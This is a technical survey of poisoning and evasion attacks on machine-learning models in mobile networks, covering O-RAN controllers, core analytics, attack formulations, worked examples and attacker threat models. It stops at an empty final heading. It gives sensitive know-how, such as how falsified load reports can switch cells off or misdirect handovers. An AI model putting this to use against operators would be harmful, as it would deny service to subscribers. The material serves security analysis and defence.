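# Poisoning and evasion attacks on machine learning in mobile networks: attack surfaces and threat models

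## Where machine learning sits in a mobile network

Running a mobile network involves deciding which cell should serve each phone, which base stations can go into sleep mode at night, and how to divide capacity among customers. Engineers have long made these decisions with fixed settings and simple rules. Machine-learning models can take over some of them, because they can predict demand and respond to it in less than a second.

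Machine learning models in a mobile network depend on measurements from the network's own equipment and from its users' phones. An attacker who controls one of these sources can corrupt the data a model learns from (poisoning) or falsify the inputs a trained model receives in operation (evasion). Assessing either attack requires knowing where the models run, what data they receive and what their outputs change.

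### One connection from phone to core

While a train passenger watches a video, her phone (user equipment, or UE) measures the strength and quality of signals from its own and neighbouring cells and sends the results to the base station. The base station divides the radio channel among the phones in the cell and records the number of active users, the share of radio capacity in use, each user's throughput and delay, and the number of handovers (transfers of a live connection from one cell to another) that succeeded or failed. These statistics make up the performance reports, called KPM or KPI in the standards, that most models in the radio network take as input.

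The passenger's packets then cross the transport network, which consists of the switches and links between the base stations and the core. Where the operator uses software-defined networking (SDN), a central controller computes the paths, installs forwarding rules in the switches and reads their packet and byte counters. A model that predicts congestion for the controller uses those counters as input. The path may also include an edge server, a computer near the base stations for applications that cannot tolerate the delay of a distant data centre. The edge server can also host machine-learning functions, and it reports its load and response times.

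The core admits subscribers and connects them to outside networks. *Towards Supporting Intelligence in 5G/6G Core Networks* (Chouman, Manias and Shami, 2022) describes its main parts. The access and mobility function handles signalling with the phone and the radio network. The session management function opens, changes and closes each phone's data session, and it controls the user plane function, which forwards the traffic. A policy function sets the rules, and another function assigns phones to slices, which are portions of the network that an operator reserves for one service or customer.

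### The opened base station

In a traditional base station, one manufacturer supplies the hardware, the software and the proprietary interfaces between them. O-RAN, the open radio access network, is an attempt to end this dependence on a single supplier. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, trace it to 2018, when AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to specify open interfaces between the parts.

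The European standards institute ETSI republishes the O-RAN Alliance's specifications, and its *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) gives the current layout. The radio unit sends and receives the signal and does the lowest layer of processing. The distributed unit schedules transmissions. The central unit is split into a user plane, which carries the subscriber's data, and a control plane, which manages connections, including handovers.

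Two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs) sit above these units and run software that third parties may write. The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, whose loops take longer than 1 second, and is part of the service management and orchestration framework (SMO). The distributed unit still makes the decisions that are needed in under 10 milliseconds, such as radio scheduling.

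Four interfaces matter for the models:

- E2 connects the near-real-time RIC with the distributed and central units. Performance reports travel up and control commands travel down.
- A1 connects the two RICs. The non-real-time RIC uses it to send policies, background information and instructions for managing models.
- O1 connects the SMO with the radio network's components and carries configuration and slower performance data.
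- R1 connects rApps with the platform that hosts them.

Exactly one near-real-time RIC controls each distributed or central unit, but one RIC can control many units, so a single faulty model can misdirect cells across a whole district. ETSI requires the base station to keep providing service if the near-real-time RIC fails. This protects against a RIC that stops sending commands, but not against one that keeps issuing well-formed, mistaken commands, because the requirement does not count that as a failure.

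### Traffic steering, stage by stage

Traffic steering assigns phones to cells so that each gets acceptable service and no cell overloads. In the reference software that the O-RAN Software Community's *User’s Guide* describes, five xApps on the near-real-time RIC divide the work. (The Community is an open-source project that turns the Alliance's specifications into running code.)

First, a monitoring xApp gathers performance reports over E2 and writes them to the shared data layer, a store that the other xApps read from. An anomaly-detection xApp regularly checks the phone records and flags phones with degraded service. In the guide's example, it flags "Train passenger 2", whose signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio have dropped. The steering xApp forwards that name to a prediction xApp, which looks up measurements for the phone and the surrounding cells, computes features from them (the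 numerical inputs a model needs), and returns the predicted throughput for each cell.

The predicted download rates for this passenger are 2 million in her current cell and 1 million and 5 million in two neighbouring cells. The operator has set a rule over A1 to move any phone whose current cell is more than 5 percent worse than a neighbour. The steering xApp therefore requests a handover to the cell with the predicted rate of 5 million. A control xApp turns the request into an E2 command, and the central unit carries it out.

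Predictions run only for flagged phones, so if the anomaly detector misses a badly served phone, that phone stays on its current cell, however good the predictor is. The guide also does not describe any check of the prediction against a second source before the command goes out. The steering xApp logs afterwards whether the command succeeded, but a successful command does not necessarily improve the passenger's video.

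Prediction and steering both run on the near-real-time RIC for two reasons, according to design notes by the O-RAN Software Community. The predictor needs a lot of radio data for every phone of interest, and a prediction loses its value if the action comes late. Sharing a controller avoids moving that data and avoids the delay of sending messages over A1.

Training the model is a slower process than using it, and Habler and colleagues name the components involved. A data lake stores the raw reports. A data host extracts and checks them and prepares a dataset, and a feature store keeps the computed features. The training host fits the model and tests it before release. A model catalogue stores the finished file, and a serving host, in this case on the near-real-time RIC, loads the file and produces predictions. Either RIC can hold these components. Central and distributed units can run finished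 models but not train them, and radio units can't do either.

In practice, training usually happens in the SMO. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the SMO has a view of the whole network and stores its history. For traffic steering, the SMO collects reports over O1, trains the model, and sends it to the near-real-time RIC, which uses it to make predictions.

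A model's life cycle continues after deployment. The European research partnership SNS JU (2026) includes continuous monitoring and retraining among its stages, and under a draft by 3GPP, the body that writes the 5G standards, a drop in a model's performance would trigger an update. Radio conditions change as people move, buildings go up and operators add cells, so a steering model that was never retrained would gradually become less accurate. But each retraining is also another opportunity for false data to enter the model.

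### Analytics in the core

The core network has a dedicated function for models, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which 3GPP splits into a part that trains models and a part that runs them. The NWDAF collects data from other core functions, computes statistics or predictions, and sends them to the functions that subscribe. For example, the policy function can use the analytics in its decisions, and the slice selection function can use predicted load.

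*Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source NWDAF that shows normal operation from end to end. The NWDAF subscribes to the user plane function and specifies which data to receive, such as traffic volume per data flow, and how often, such as every second or every ten seconds. It stores the time-stamped reports in a database. An analysis engine requests a suitable model from a provisioning service and applies it to the stored data. If the result marks a phone as abnormal, the session management function, which checks the NWDAF's reports periodically, closes that phone's data session. Engineers call this cycle, in which no person approves the disconnection, a closed loop.

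3GPP's category of abnormal behaviour covers unexpected changes of location, possible participation in a denial-of-service attack and overly frequent attempts to access a service. The recommended responses go as far as barring a phone from new sessions for a set time. A false alarm can therefore leave a subscriber unable to connect, whereas an error of the same size in traffic steering might only slow her downloads.

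### Models that shape their own training data

In the use-case specification that ETSI published in August 2025, the data required for traffic steering include the load of each cell, the throughput of each user, and the counts of successful and failed handovers. All of these depend on earlier steering decisions. When the model moves phones between cells, it changes the load, which is recorded in the next reports and eventually enters the next training set.

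Suppose the predictor underrates one cell. The steering xApp then sends few phones there, and the phones sent elsewhere never measure what that cell would have given them. The error may correct itself, since the few phones left in the cell have little competition and report high speeds, or it may persist if there are too few of them for the training data to show the difference. The outcome depends on the traffic and on how the engineers select the data. An attacker who can influence the initial error may get the network to generate some of the data that reinforces it.

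The same difficulty arises in the core. Once the session management function has disconnected a suspect phone, the phone sends no more traffic, so the NWDAF cannot determine whether it would have proved harmless. 3GPP partly addresses this by allowing a function that consumes analytics to notify the NWDAF that it has acted on them, and that the action may have altered the "ground truth data" against which engineers would check the prediction. The notification cannot replace the observation that the action prevented.

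3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network lets a base station use measurements, feedback and predictions from its neighbours as inputs to its own model. The interfaces between stations do not carry the purpose of the data or figures on how well the sending model performs, so a station can receive a neighbour's forecast with no indication of how accurate that neighbour's earlier forecasts were.

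An rApp for slice capacity trains on reports collected over days, weeks or months, according to ETSI. It then predicts the demand in each slice, such as evening video in residential areas, and reallocates resources in advance. False reports from one week could stay in the training data long after the faulty equipment has gone.

### Functions, errors and maturity

Machine learning has many uses in a mobile network besides traffic steering. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) examines an xApp that classifies radio interference and an rApp that saves power. The table lists these with the other functions, and its last column gives the most advanced state that the standards and research documents establish for each.

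| Function | Usual place of the model | Effect of a wrong output | Documented state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic steering | Near-real-time RIC | A phone moves to a slower or fuller cell, or drops its connection in a failed handover | O-RAN use case with open-source reference software |
| Energy saving | Non-real-time RIC | A cell shuts down while people need it, or runs empty and wastes power | O-RAN use case; Gajjar and colleagues ran an rApp on an emulator |
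| Slice capacity | Non-real-time RIC | One service runs short while another holds idle capacity | O-RAN use case |
| Interference classification | Near-real-time RIC | The base station adapts to interference that is absent, or fails to adapt to real interference | Gajjar and colleagues ran an xApp on an over-the-air testbed |
| Detection of abnormal phones | NWDAF | An ordinary subscriber loses service, or an attacker keeps it | 3GPP analytics type; open-source closed loop by Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues |
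| Mobility prediction | NWDAF | The core prepares for a phone in the wrong area | 3GPP analytics type |

The clearest sign of commercial use is in the NWDAF. In 2022, Chouman and colleagues described industrial versions that continuously monitored functions, slices and phones and provided closed-loop automation for third-party functions in the core. Open-source work lagged behind. In 2025, Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues found that most open implementations produced analytics that nothing acted on.

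The documents suggest that the RICs are at an earlier stage. ETSI's use-case specification of August 2025 still describes the typical controls for traffic management as "largely static", and in December 2025 Gajjar and colleagues described O-RAN's adoption as "impending". The O-RAN Alliance is still developing the standards. *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024* lists the first conformance tests for R1, which contain a single test procedure, and the first report on conflicts between xApps that issue competing commands. The first specification of the SMO's architecture followed in *76 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2025*.

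The O-RAN Software Community's reference software for traffic steering began as a demonstration. For the early Cherry release, the community planned to train the throughput predictor on data from a commercial radio simulator and send the handover command to a simulated base station. By the later F release, it noted that the anomaly detector was still working on static data.

Some functions are further from commercial use. Mayhoub and colleagues classify as a research proposal dApps, which would run models inside the distributed and central units in under 10 milliseconds. Miermont (2026) writes in *Investigating Online Attacks on Mobile Network Forecasters under Temporal Constraints* that traffic forecasting for resource allocation is "increasingly being explored". *An Overview and Solution for Democratizing AI Workflows at the Network Edge* (2024) presents a research system that runs the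 whole cycle of training and deployment at the edge on clusters of mixed hardware. On larger datasets, it was up to 73 percent faster than the open O-RAN framework it was compared with.

The standards do not show how many operators have enabled learned models in live networks. Standards bodies specify interfaces but do not count installations, and 3GPP expressly leaves algorithms and models outside its scope. A manufacturer can therefore sell a base station that contains a model, and no one could tell from the standard or the interfaces.

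## What poisoning and evasion are

Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs fit a set of past examples. Poisoning interferes with this process so that the model ends up with distorted parameters. Evasion takes place when the model is in operation and its parameters are fixed, so it works only through the input.

The literature on mobile networks sometimes uses "poisoning" for evasion attacks. Mayhoub and colleagues distinguish altered training samples from altered run-time inputs, but they also use "KPM poisoning" for false performance reports that an attacker injects into a running control loop. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) likewise uses the word for false reports that distort the predictions of the near-real-time RIC. Both attacks are evasion unless someone trains a model on the false reports.

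### Evasion as a search

Let x be the input to a model f, for example a list with a cell's load, its number of active phones and their average throughput. Let y be the correct output. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's actual output is. The attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d in D

D is the set of changes that the attacker can make and that the network will accept. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), D contains every change of size at most ε. A common measure of size is the max norm, under which no number in the input may change by more than ε. *Wild Patterns* (2017) adds a lower and an upper bound for each number. The formula can then describe an attacker who controls a cell's load reports but cannot influence the phones' signal measurements, because the bounds can hold those measurements at their true values.

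The attacker may accept any wrong output or may want a particular one, such as "switch this cell off". To get a particular output, the attacker minimises the loss measured against that output instead of maximising the loss against the correct one.

### The largest shift of a linear score

A small change to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

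score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose that a cell goes to sleep when the score passes some threshold, and that the attacker can move each input by at most ε. The changes d₁ to dₙ shift the score by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. No term in this sum can exceed ε times the absolute value of its weight. A term reaches that maximum when the attacker raises the input by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. The limit on one input does not depend on what happens to the others, so the attacker can reach the maximum for all of them together:

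largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a model has 100 inputs whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.02, the largest shift is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.02, a tenth as large. This is why a model that is accurate on noisy measurements can still fail under attack. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its brightness range, with the sign chosen by the rule above, raised the error rate to 99 percent.

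The sum grows with the number of inputs, and images have hundreds or thousands of pixels. Many network functions take far fewer inputs. The traffic-steering classifier that Habler and colleagues attacked takes about two dozen, several of which are identifiers and timestamps. Unless some of the weights are large, tiny changes to so few inputs add up to little, so the attacker has to make bigger ones.

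### How attackers find the change

Most models are not linear, but many behave almost linearly near any given input, and gradient-based evasion relies on this. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues treat the gradient as if it were the weights of a linear model and move each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign for that value. One such step, with ε again a quarter of the brightness range, caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4 percent of handwritten digits. Taking several smaller steps usually finds a stronger attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, propose that designers use gradient-based attacks to test how each candidate model performs under attack before choosing one.

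An attacker needs the model's internals to compute the gradient. Query-based evasion works without them: the attacker submits inputs, observes the outputs and uses the differences to estimate how to change the input. Habler and colleagues used such a method on the part of the O-RAN reference software that grades a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. The grading model is a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, and has no useful gradient. The method starts with one poor and one excellent signal and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary between the two grades. It then estimates the direction of the boundary, adjusts the signal accordingly and repeats the search. In the case they illustrate, the model graded the final signal as poor, although thresholds set by experts rated it excellent. They worked on stored data, so a real attacker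 would still have to make a phone produce that signal.

Surrogate-based evasion needs few or no queries to the target model. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, trains her own model on it, uses that model's gradients to craft a misleading input, and sends the input to the target. This can work because inputs that mislead one model often mislead others with a different design or different training data. *Wild Patterns* recommends the same method for targets without gradients, such as decision trees.

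All these methods compute a separate change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every input. The attacker finds it by maximising the average loss over many inputs. It may be weaker than a change computed for one particular input, but the attacker doesn't have to compute anything while the control loop is running. Gajjar and colleagues used universal perturbations against their power-saving rApp. Each sector of the site has one coverage cell, which keeps the area connected, and two capacity cells, which add throughput at busy times. The rApp reads how much of the radio capacity these cells and their neighbours are using and chooses among six commands that switch one or both capacity cells on or off. The perturbation is targeted, meaning that it pushes varied inputs towards one command chosen beforehand.

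### Poisoning as a problem on two levels

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks training points and the defender then fits the model to them, without knowing which are false. Let T be the genuine training data, P the attacker's points and V a set of clean examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail. The attacker's problem is:

maximise over P the loss of θ* on V,

where θ* are the parameters that minimise the training loss on T and P together

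The second line is ordinary training. The attacker can influence θ* only through P. Poisoning takes much more computation than evasion because trying a different P in principle means retraining the model. *Wild Patterns* describes a shortcut based on the fact that the training loss is flat at the fitted parameters. From this condition, the attacker can calculate how the parameters would move if a false point moved slightly. For deep neural networks, this calculation takes too much computation and is too unstable, and an alternative method works backwards through the steps of training.

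### An energy-saving function, worked through

Suppose a function decides every day whether to switch a cell off between two and three in the morning. It takes the cell's load in that hour on each of the last 10 days and switches the cell off if the mean is below 20 percent. The mean is a model with one parameter. Calculating it is the defender's fitting step, because the mean is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ten loads.

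The true load is always 30 percent. An attacker who controls the load reports replaces some of them with zeros. Each zero lowers the mean by 3 percentage points.

| False zeros among the ten values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |

The cell stays on with three zeros but switches off with four, even though demand has not changed. *KPI Poisoning* rates the severity of false reports for energy saving as high because switching off a group of cells would disconnect many phones or at least force needless handovers.

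Suppose the attacker sends the zeros on days 1 to 4 and then stops, and the network keeps estimating demand while the cell is off, so that a true value of 30 percent arrives every day. On day 5 the average over the previous ten days includes four zeros, and the function switches the cell off. All four zeros stay in the window through day 11. On day 12 the oldest drops out, the mean returns to 21 percent, and the cell comes back on. The four false reports therefore keep the cell off for seven nights after the attacker has stopped.

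The recovery depends on the assumption about demand. If a cell records a load of zero while it is switched off, each night off adds a real zero to the window, so the mean keeps falling and the cell is never switched back on.

The median of the ten values is the average of the fifth and sixth in sorted order. With four zeros, both of these are still true values, so the median stays at 30 percent. With five zeros, they are 0 and 30, so the median falls to 15 percent and the cell switches off. With the median, the attacker therefore needs one more false report in this example. The median helps more against a few extreme values than against an attacker who can falsify half of the window.

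A longer window is harder to move but slower to recover. Over 30 days the attacker would need 11 zeros, and the cell would stay off for 20 nights after the last one arrived. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study this trade-off for an intrusion detector that keeps a running mean of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic is too far from that mean. The number of false points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance she wants to move the mean if the detector keeps all past data, but only linearly if it keeps a fixed number of points. However, a detector that keeps all past data adapts poorly to legitimate changes in traffic.

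Suppose instead that a rule reads only the current report and switches the cell off if the load is below 20 percent. A single false report of zero load would switch it off. This attack is evasion, because the rule has not changed and the next true report of 30 percent switches the cell back on. The ten-day function could also be described as a fixed rule, with ten numbers as its input. For a simple mean, the choice of term is partly a convention, which Kloft and Laskov follow by treating the mean as what the detector learns. The practical difference is that the damage lasts longer in the ten-day function, where a false report affects decisions made after the attacker has stopped.

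### Labels, features, updates and backdoors

The zeros in the example lower the estimates generally. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack indiscriminate if it aims to make a model worse in general, and targeted if it aims to cause errors on particular inputs, such as one district's loads on one evening.

Many models learn from features paired with correct answers, called labels. In label poisoning, the attacker leaves the features alone and changes the labels, for example by marking records of attack traffic as normal. Flipping labels at random can be far less effective than flipping the most damaging set, but finding that set is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations. In feature poisoning, the attacker changes the features. Cinà and colleagues call this a clean-label attack if the labels remain correct. Such an attack can succeed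 even when a human expert checks every label.

The distinction between labels and features is less sharp in a mobile network than in image recognition. A model that predicts throughput trains on earlier measurements as features and the throughput measured afterwards as the label. If both come from the same base station, whoever controls that station can alter both.

An attacker can also corrupt training without altering any data. In federated learning, sites train on their own data and send in model updates, so a malicious site can send an update that no honest training would have produced. The damage from one bad update depends on how the network combines it with the others. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, define poisoning as the manipulation of training data, labels, gradients or model updates.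 Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, also count it as poisoning when an intruder takes the file of a centrally stored model and trains it further to alter its outputs.

A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants in training and later activates with a trigger. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and have the label she wants, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The model works normally on all other inputs, so tests on clean data do not reveal the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trigger. A patch replaces a few neighbouring values with a fixed pattern. A functional trigger blends a faint pattern into the whole input. A semantic trigger is a natural-looking change, such as sunglasses on a face. In performance reports, the equivalent of a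 patch might be an unusual combination of values in two or three fields that makes a steering model prefer one cell.

A backdoor requires the attacker to act at both stages, first corrupting the training and later getting the trigger into a live input. The live trigger must normally match the planted one exactly, which is harder with radio measurements, because they fluctuate, than with reports the attacker writes herself.

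Backdoors suit a dishonest supplier who trains a model for an operator. The operator will test the model before accepting it, and a backdoored model would pass a test that a model bad at everything would fail. Cinà and colleagues mention sponge poisoning as another way to pass such a test. It leaves the model's accuracy intact but makes it slower, which is a serious fault in a near-real-time control loop.

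### Hard cases

An evasion input can differ greatly from the true one. Suppose a compromised base station reports a load of zero when the true load is 30 percent. This is evasion, although the attacker can find the false value easily, without gradients, queries or a surrogate model. Habler and colleagues describe an evasion input as very similar to one that the model classifies correctly, which would exclude this case. *Wild Patterns* argues that the requirement of minimal change is a misconception that comes from early research, which used tiny changes to study the instability of neural networks. An attacker will make as large a change as D allows if that makes the wrong output more certain.

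This attack does need a different defense from a subtle one. The rule gives the right answer for the input it receives, since a cell with no load should be off, and a model without machine learning would make the same mistake. As *Wild Patterns* points out, no learning algorithm can tell a falsified input from a genuine one if both have the same features. The defender needs other information about the cell, because training a model to withstand small changes does not help here.

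Jamming changes a model's inputs without any false report. A jammer transmits noise, phones measure poor signal quality and report it accurately, and the steering model moves them to another cell. That decision is sensible, so the attack is ordinary denial of service. It becomes evasion if the attacker shapes the signal to make the model err, for example so that a classifier misclassifies harmful interference as harmless. *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks in which a fake base station adds such a signal to existing transmissions. It notes that the method resembles jamming and usually has a similar effect, reducing data rates and causing customers to lose services. An operator may not be able to distinguish the two attacks by looking only at the outage.

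Jamming counts as evasion when it leads the model to a decision that is wrong for the actual conditions. For example, an attacker may transmit only when phones take their measurements. Each measurement is accurate, but together they misrepresent the channel, and the model moves phones away from a good cell.

Staged behaviour is harder to classify because the reports accurately record what happened. Suppose the true load in the energy-saving example is 10 percent, so the cell should be off. An attacker brings in phones that download large files between two and three in the morning, adding 30 percentage points to the load. If she does this on four of the ten days, the mean rises to 22 percent and the cell stays on, wasting power on nights when her phones are gone. Kloft and Laskov describe a similar attacker, who cannot alter stored data but can add to it by sending her own traffic.

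This counts as poisoning because the attacker crafted the data to make the model misestimate normal demand. A four-night festival would produce identical records without any attack. The two cases differ in intent, which the data do not show, so a defence that uses only the data has to treat them alike.

One false value can serve both attacks. Habler and colleagues point out that the traffic-steering models are retrained on data collected in operation, and that nothing checks the cell and phone measurements for this kind of manipulation. A phone that sends a manipulated signal causes a wrong classification, which is evasion. The network then stores the signal with the wrong classification. If the next model is trained on this data, the attacker has also poisoned that model without needing access to the training system, and it may misclassify other people's phones.

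Habler and colleagues describe this route but did not test it. Zolotukhin and colleagues doubt that poisoning is realistic in 5G, and think it can succeed only if the data processing has a major flaw, such as a training set from an untrusted source. An operator that retrains on unchecked reports from phones and base stations is already using a source it cannot fully trust, so the two groups disagree about how many operators would do this.

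### What limits the attacker

The definition of evasion depends on D, the set of allowed changes. In research on images, human perception sets the limit. *Parseval Networks* requires the changed picture to be hardly distinguishable from the original to a person. Perin and colleagues apply this idea to 6G, describing evasion as perturbations that remain "imperceptible to humans". But nobody looks at each performance report before a control loop acts on it, and a person who did would not know what the right numbers should be, so a load of 12 percent would not look wrong to them in the way that a distorted photograph does.

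In a network, the limits come from automatic plausibility checks and from physical relations between measurements. The simplest check rejects values outside an allowed range. If the energy-saving function rejected every load below 10 percent, the attacker could send loads of 10 percent instead of zero. She would need six of them, because five would bring the mean to exactly 20 percent and the cell would stay on. The check makes the attack harder, but its minimum cannot be raised much further if genuine loads in that hour sometimes fall to 10 percent. The more a quantity varies naturally, the more an attacker can change it without failing the check. In images, by contrast, the allowed change is small for nearly every picture.

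An attacker can shift the mean gradually until a check against recent history rejects true values. Suppose the function accepts a load only if it is within 8 points of the current mean. The attacker reports 22 percent on the first day and then always stays 8 points below the falling mean. After nine days the mean is 19 percent and the cell goes off. When she stops, the check rejects the true load of 30 percent as implausible because it is 11 points from the mean. An operator could notice this from the number of rejected reports, and Kloft and Laskov use the same fact. They show that there can be a strict upper bound on how far she can move the mean if the operator limits how much ordinary data the detector may reject, or if the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic.

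Physical consistency is a stronger constraint, because measurements depend on one another. A cell with a load of zero cannot deliver 50 megabits per second to 40 phones. *Wild Patterns* gives a similar example from malware detection, where the attacker can add instructions to a program but cannot remove the ones that do the harm. For performance reports, D contains only combinations of values that could occur.

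How much this restricts an attacker depends on where the numbers come from. Someone who controls a base station can falsify its load, throughput and number of phones together so that its report is consistent. But the core network counts the same traffic when it passes through the user plane function, and neighbouring cells record the phones that arrive from that base station's cell. To avoid contradicting these sources, the attacker would have to control them too, or keep the changes small enough to pass as measurement error.

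Some evidence suggests that false reports leave detectable traces. *Rogue Cell* (2025) presents a detector that learns to classify cells' reports as trusted or untrusted, and it reached 99.2 percent accuracy in a test with simulated attacks. An attacker who knows how a detector works can treat it as one more limit on D and search among the reports it lets through.

Image research provides little evidence about any of these limits. Losada and colleagues, for instance, tested a defence against poisoning in O-RAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. One pixel of a photograph can change without making the others impossible, but a change to a cell's load can contradict half of the cell's report.

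## How a threat model describes the attacker

An attacker's access to the network determines how much of a model's input she can change. A subscriber can make her own phone report a false signal strength, but she cannot alter the load that a cell reports. An intruder in the base station can alter both. A threat model specifies the attacker's access before testing begins. Without one, a finding that an attack misdirects 80 percent of phones is hard to use, because the attack may require only a SIM card, or it may require the password to the training server.

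### The fields

Eight items describe an attacker fully enough for someone else to repeat a test, or to judge whether it applies to their own network:

- The goal is the outcome she wants, such as slow service across a district or the best cell for her own phone.
- Her position is the equipment, account or supply contract she controls.
- Read access covers the data she can see.
- Write access covers the data, labels or software she can change.
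- Knowledge is what she knows about the model, from its general task to its exact parameters.
- Feedback is what she observes after each attempt.
- The budget limits her devices, false reports, computing time and money.
- The time before detection is how long she can continue until someone notices and removes her.

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) follows a common scheme that describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Many studies use a single label instead. As *Wild Networks* defines these labels, a white-box attacker knows the model and its features completely. A black-box attacker knows neither but can submit inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. A no-box attacker knows the training data but cannot interact with the system. These labels describe what the attacker knows and what feedback they get, but not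 what they can change, so an attacker who knows every parameter of a steering model may still control only one phone.

An attacker who can send only a few false inputs can still degrade a model's predictions. Apruzzese and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts the quality of a phone's radio channel from its last 30 reports, one per second, and keeps learning as reports arrive. The attacking phone sent one false report a minute for ten minutes. Each false report stayed in the input for 30 predictions, so the ten reports affected about half of the 600 predictions. The accumulated error was much larger when the false report was the lowest possible value than when it was within three steps of the true value.

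How long the attacker goes undetected can also determine whether the attack succeeds. In the energy-saving example, four nights of false zeros switched the cell off. An operator that catches the attacker after three nights keeps the cell on, but if it checks its reports only once a week, the cell is already off by the time it looks.

### Harms and ways in

*Machine Learning Threatens 5G Security* (Suomalainen, Juhola and colleagues, 2020) lists denial of detection and unfair use of resources among the harms, along with denial of service. In denial of detection, the attacker keeps a model from noticing something, such as a phone with degraded service. In unfair use, she gets more than her share of capacity. The attacker's goal affects what a test should measure. A test that records only the average speed across a district can reveal sabotage, but it would probably miss a selfish subscriber,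 because her gain shows on her own phone and she wants the rest of the network to keep working.

Habler and colleagues use three broader attacker goals for O-RAN: tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. In their example of denial of service, a steering model rates one cell as the best for every phone and so sends all the phones there.

Suomalainen and colleagues also name four ways an attacker can get in: compromised components, the air interface, misbehaving phones, and suppliers. Only the first requires a break-in. Anyone with a transmitter can reach the air interface, a misbehaving phone can have a valid subscription, and the operator itself installs whatever a supplier delivers.

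### What each actor can reach

Habler and colleagues divide the attacker's access and knowledge into levels. An attacker with access to the model sees either its confidence score for each possible answer or only its final decision. Access to data ranges from the processed training set, through computed features and raw data, to "sensor data", meaning whatever the attacker's own phones send. They treat access to the labels and possession of a similar reference dataset as separate capabilities. The attacker may know the model's exact algorithm and settings, only the algorithm, or only the task. Knowledge of the data has a similar scale, and its lowest level is knowledge of the statistical distribution.

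They then assign these levels to actors. The table summarizes the assignments for a model that trains on the non-real-time RIC and makes predictions on the near-real-time RIC, as in traffic steering.

| Actor | Knowledge | Data access | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Kind of raw data; the task | What its owner makes it send | Decisions |
| Developer of a data-collection application | Kind of raw data | Raw data | None |
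| Developer of the application that runs the model | Features; algorithm and settings | Features | Confidence scores |
| Developer of the near-real-time RIC's platform software | Features; algorithm and settings | Features | Confidence scores |
| Developer of software for central or distributed units | Kind of raw data | Raw data | None |
| Supplier of the container platform or hardware | Training data; algorithm and settings | Training data | Confidence scores |

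What an application developer can attack depends on the application. The developer of the data collector can falsify raw data but learns nothing about the model, while the developer of the application that runs the model has the model's file and its scores. Neither can access other applications. A supplier of the underlying platform can compromise everything that runs on it. Habler and colleagues assume for simplicity that one company supplies all the hardware and one company supplies all the container software. In a network with several suppliers, each could compromise a smaller part of the system.

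An outsider who breaks into a developer's systems gains the same access as the developer once the operator installs the next update, so none of these companies has to be malicious.

The mapping has weak points. It gives a third party that provides data or models the same capabilities as a phone, although the accompanying text describes that party as having full control of the training set, the training process and the model. The text is surely right about someone who supplies a finished model. The mapping also has no row for an attacker who only transmits radio signals, although Suomalainen and colleagues treat radio transmission as a separate entry point.

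An analyst can use the levels by comparing them with what each attack requires. Gradient-based evasion requires the exact model and knowledge of its training data. In Habler and colleagues' account, query-based evasion requires knowledge of the task and access to the scores, although the method they used, a search for the boundary between two grades, can work from decisions alone. Surrogate-based evasion requires knowledge of the task and the data's distribution, as well as a similar dataset. The poisoning methods they survey require write access to the training set.

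A phone could poison a model only if the operator retrains the model on the phone's reports. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this indirect attack using recorded network traffic and a classifier that separates active use, such as web browsing, from background activity, so that a network could give active users a better slice. Six devices, about 5 percent of the hosts, padded their traffic with extra packets and bytes, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the result. Its performance for the whole network began to fall once padded records replaced at least half of the six devices' own records. Poisoning is therefore possible this way, but in this test it took sustained effort by a noticeable share of the devices.

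### How an attacker learns which model is running

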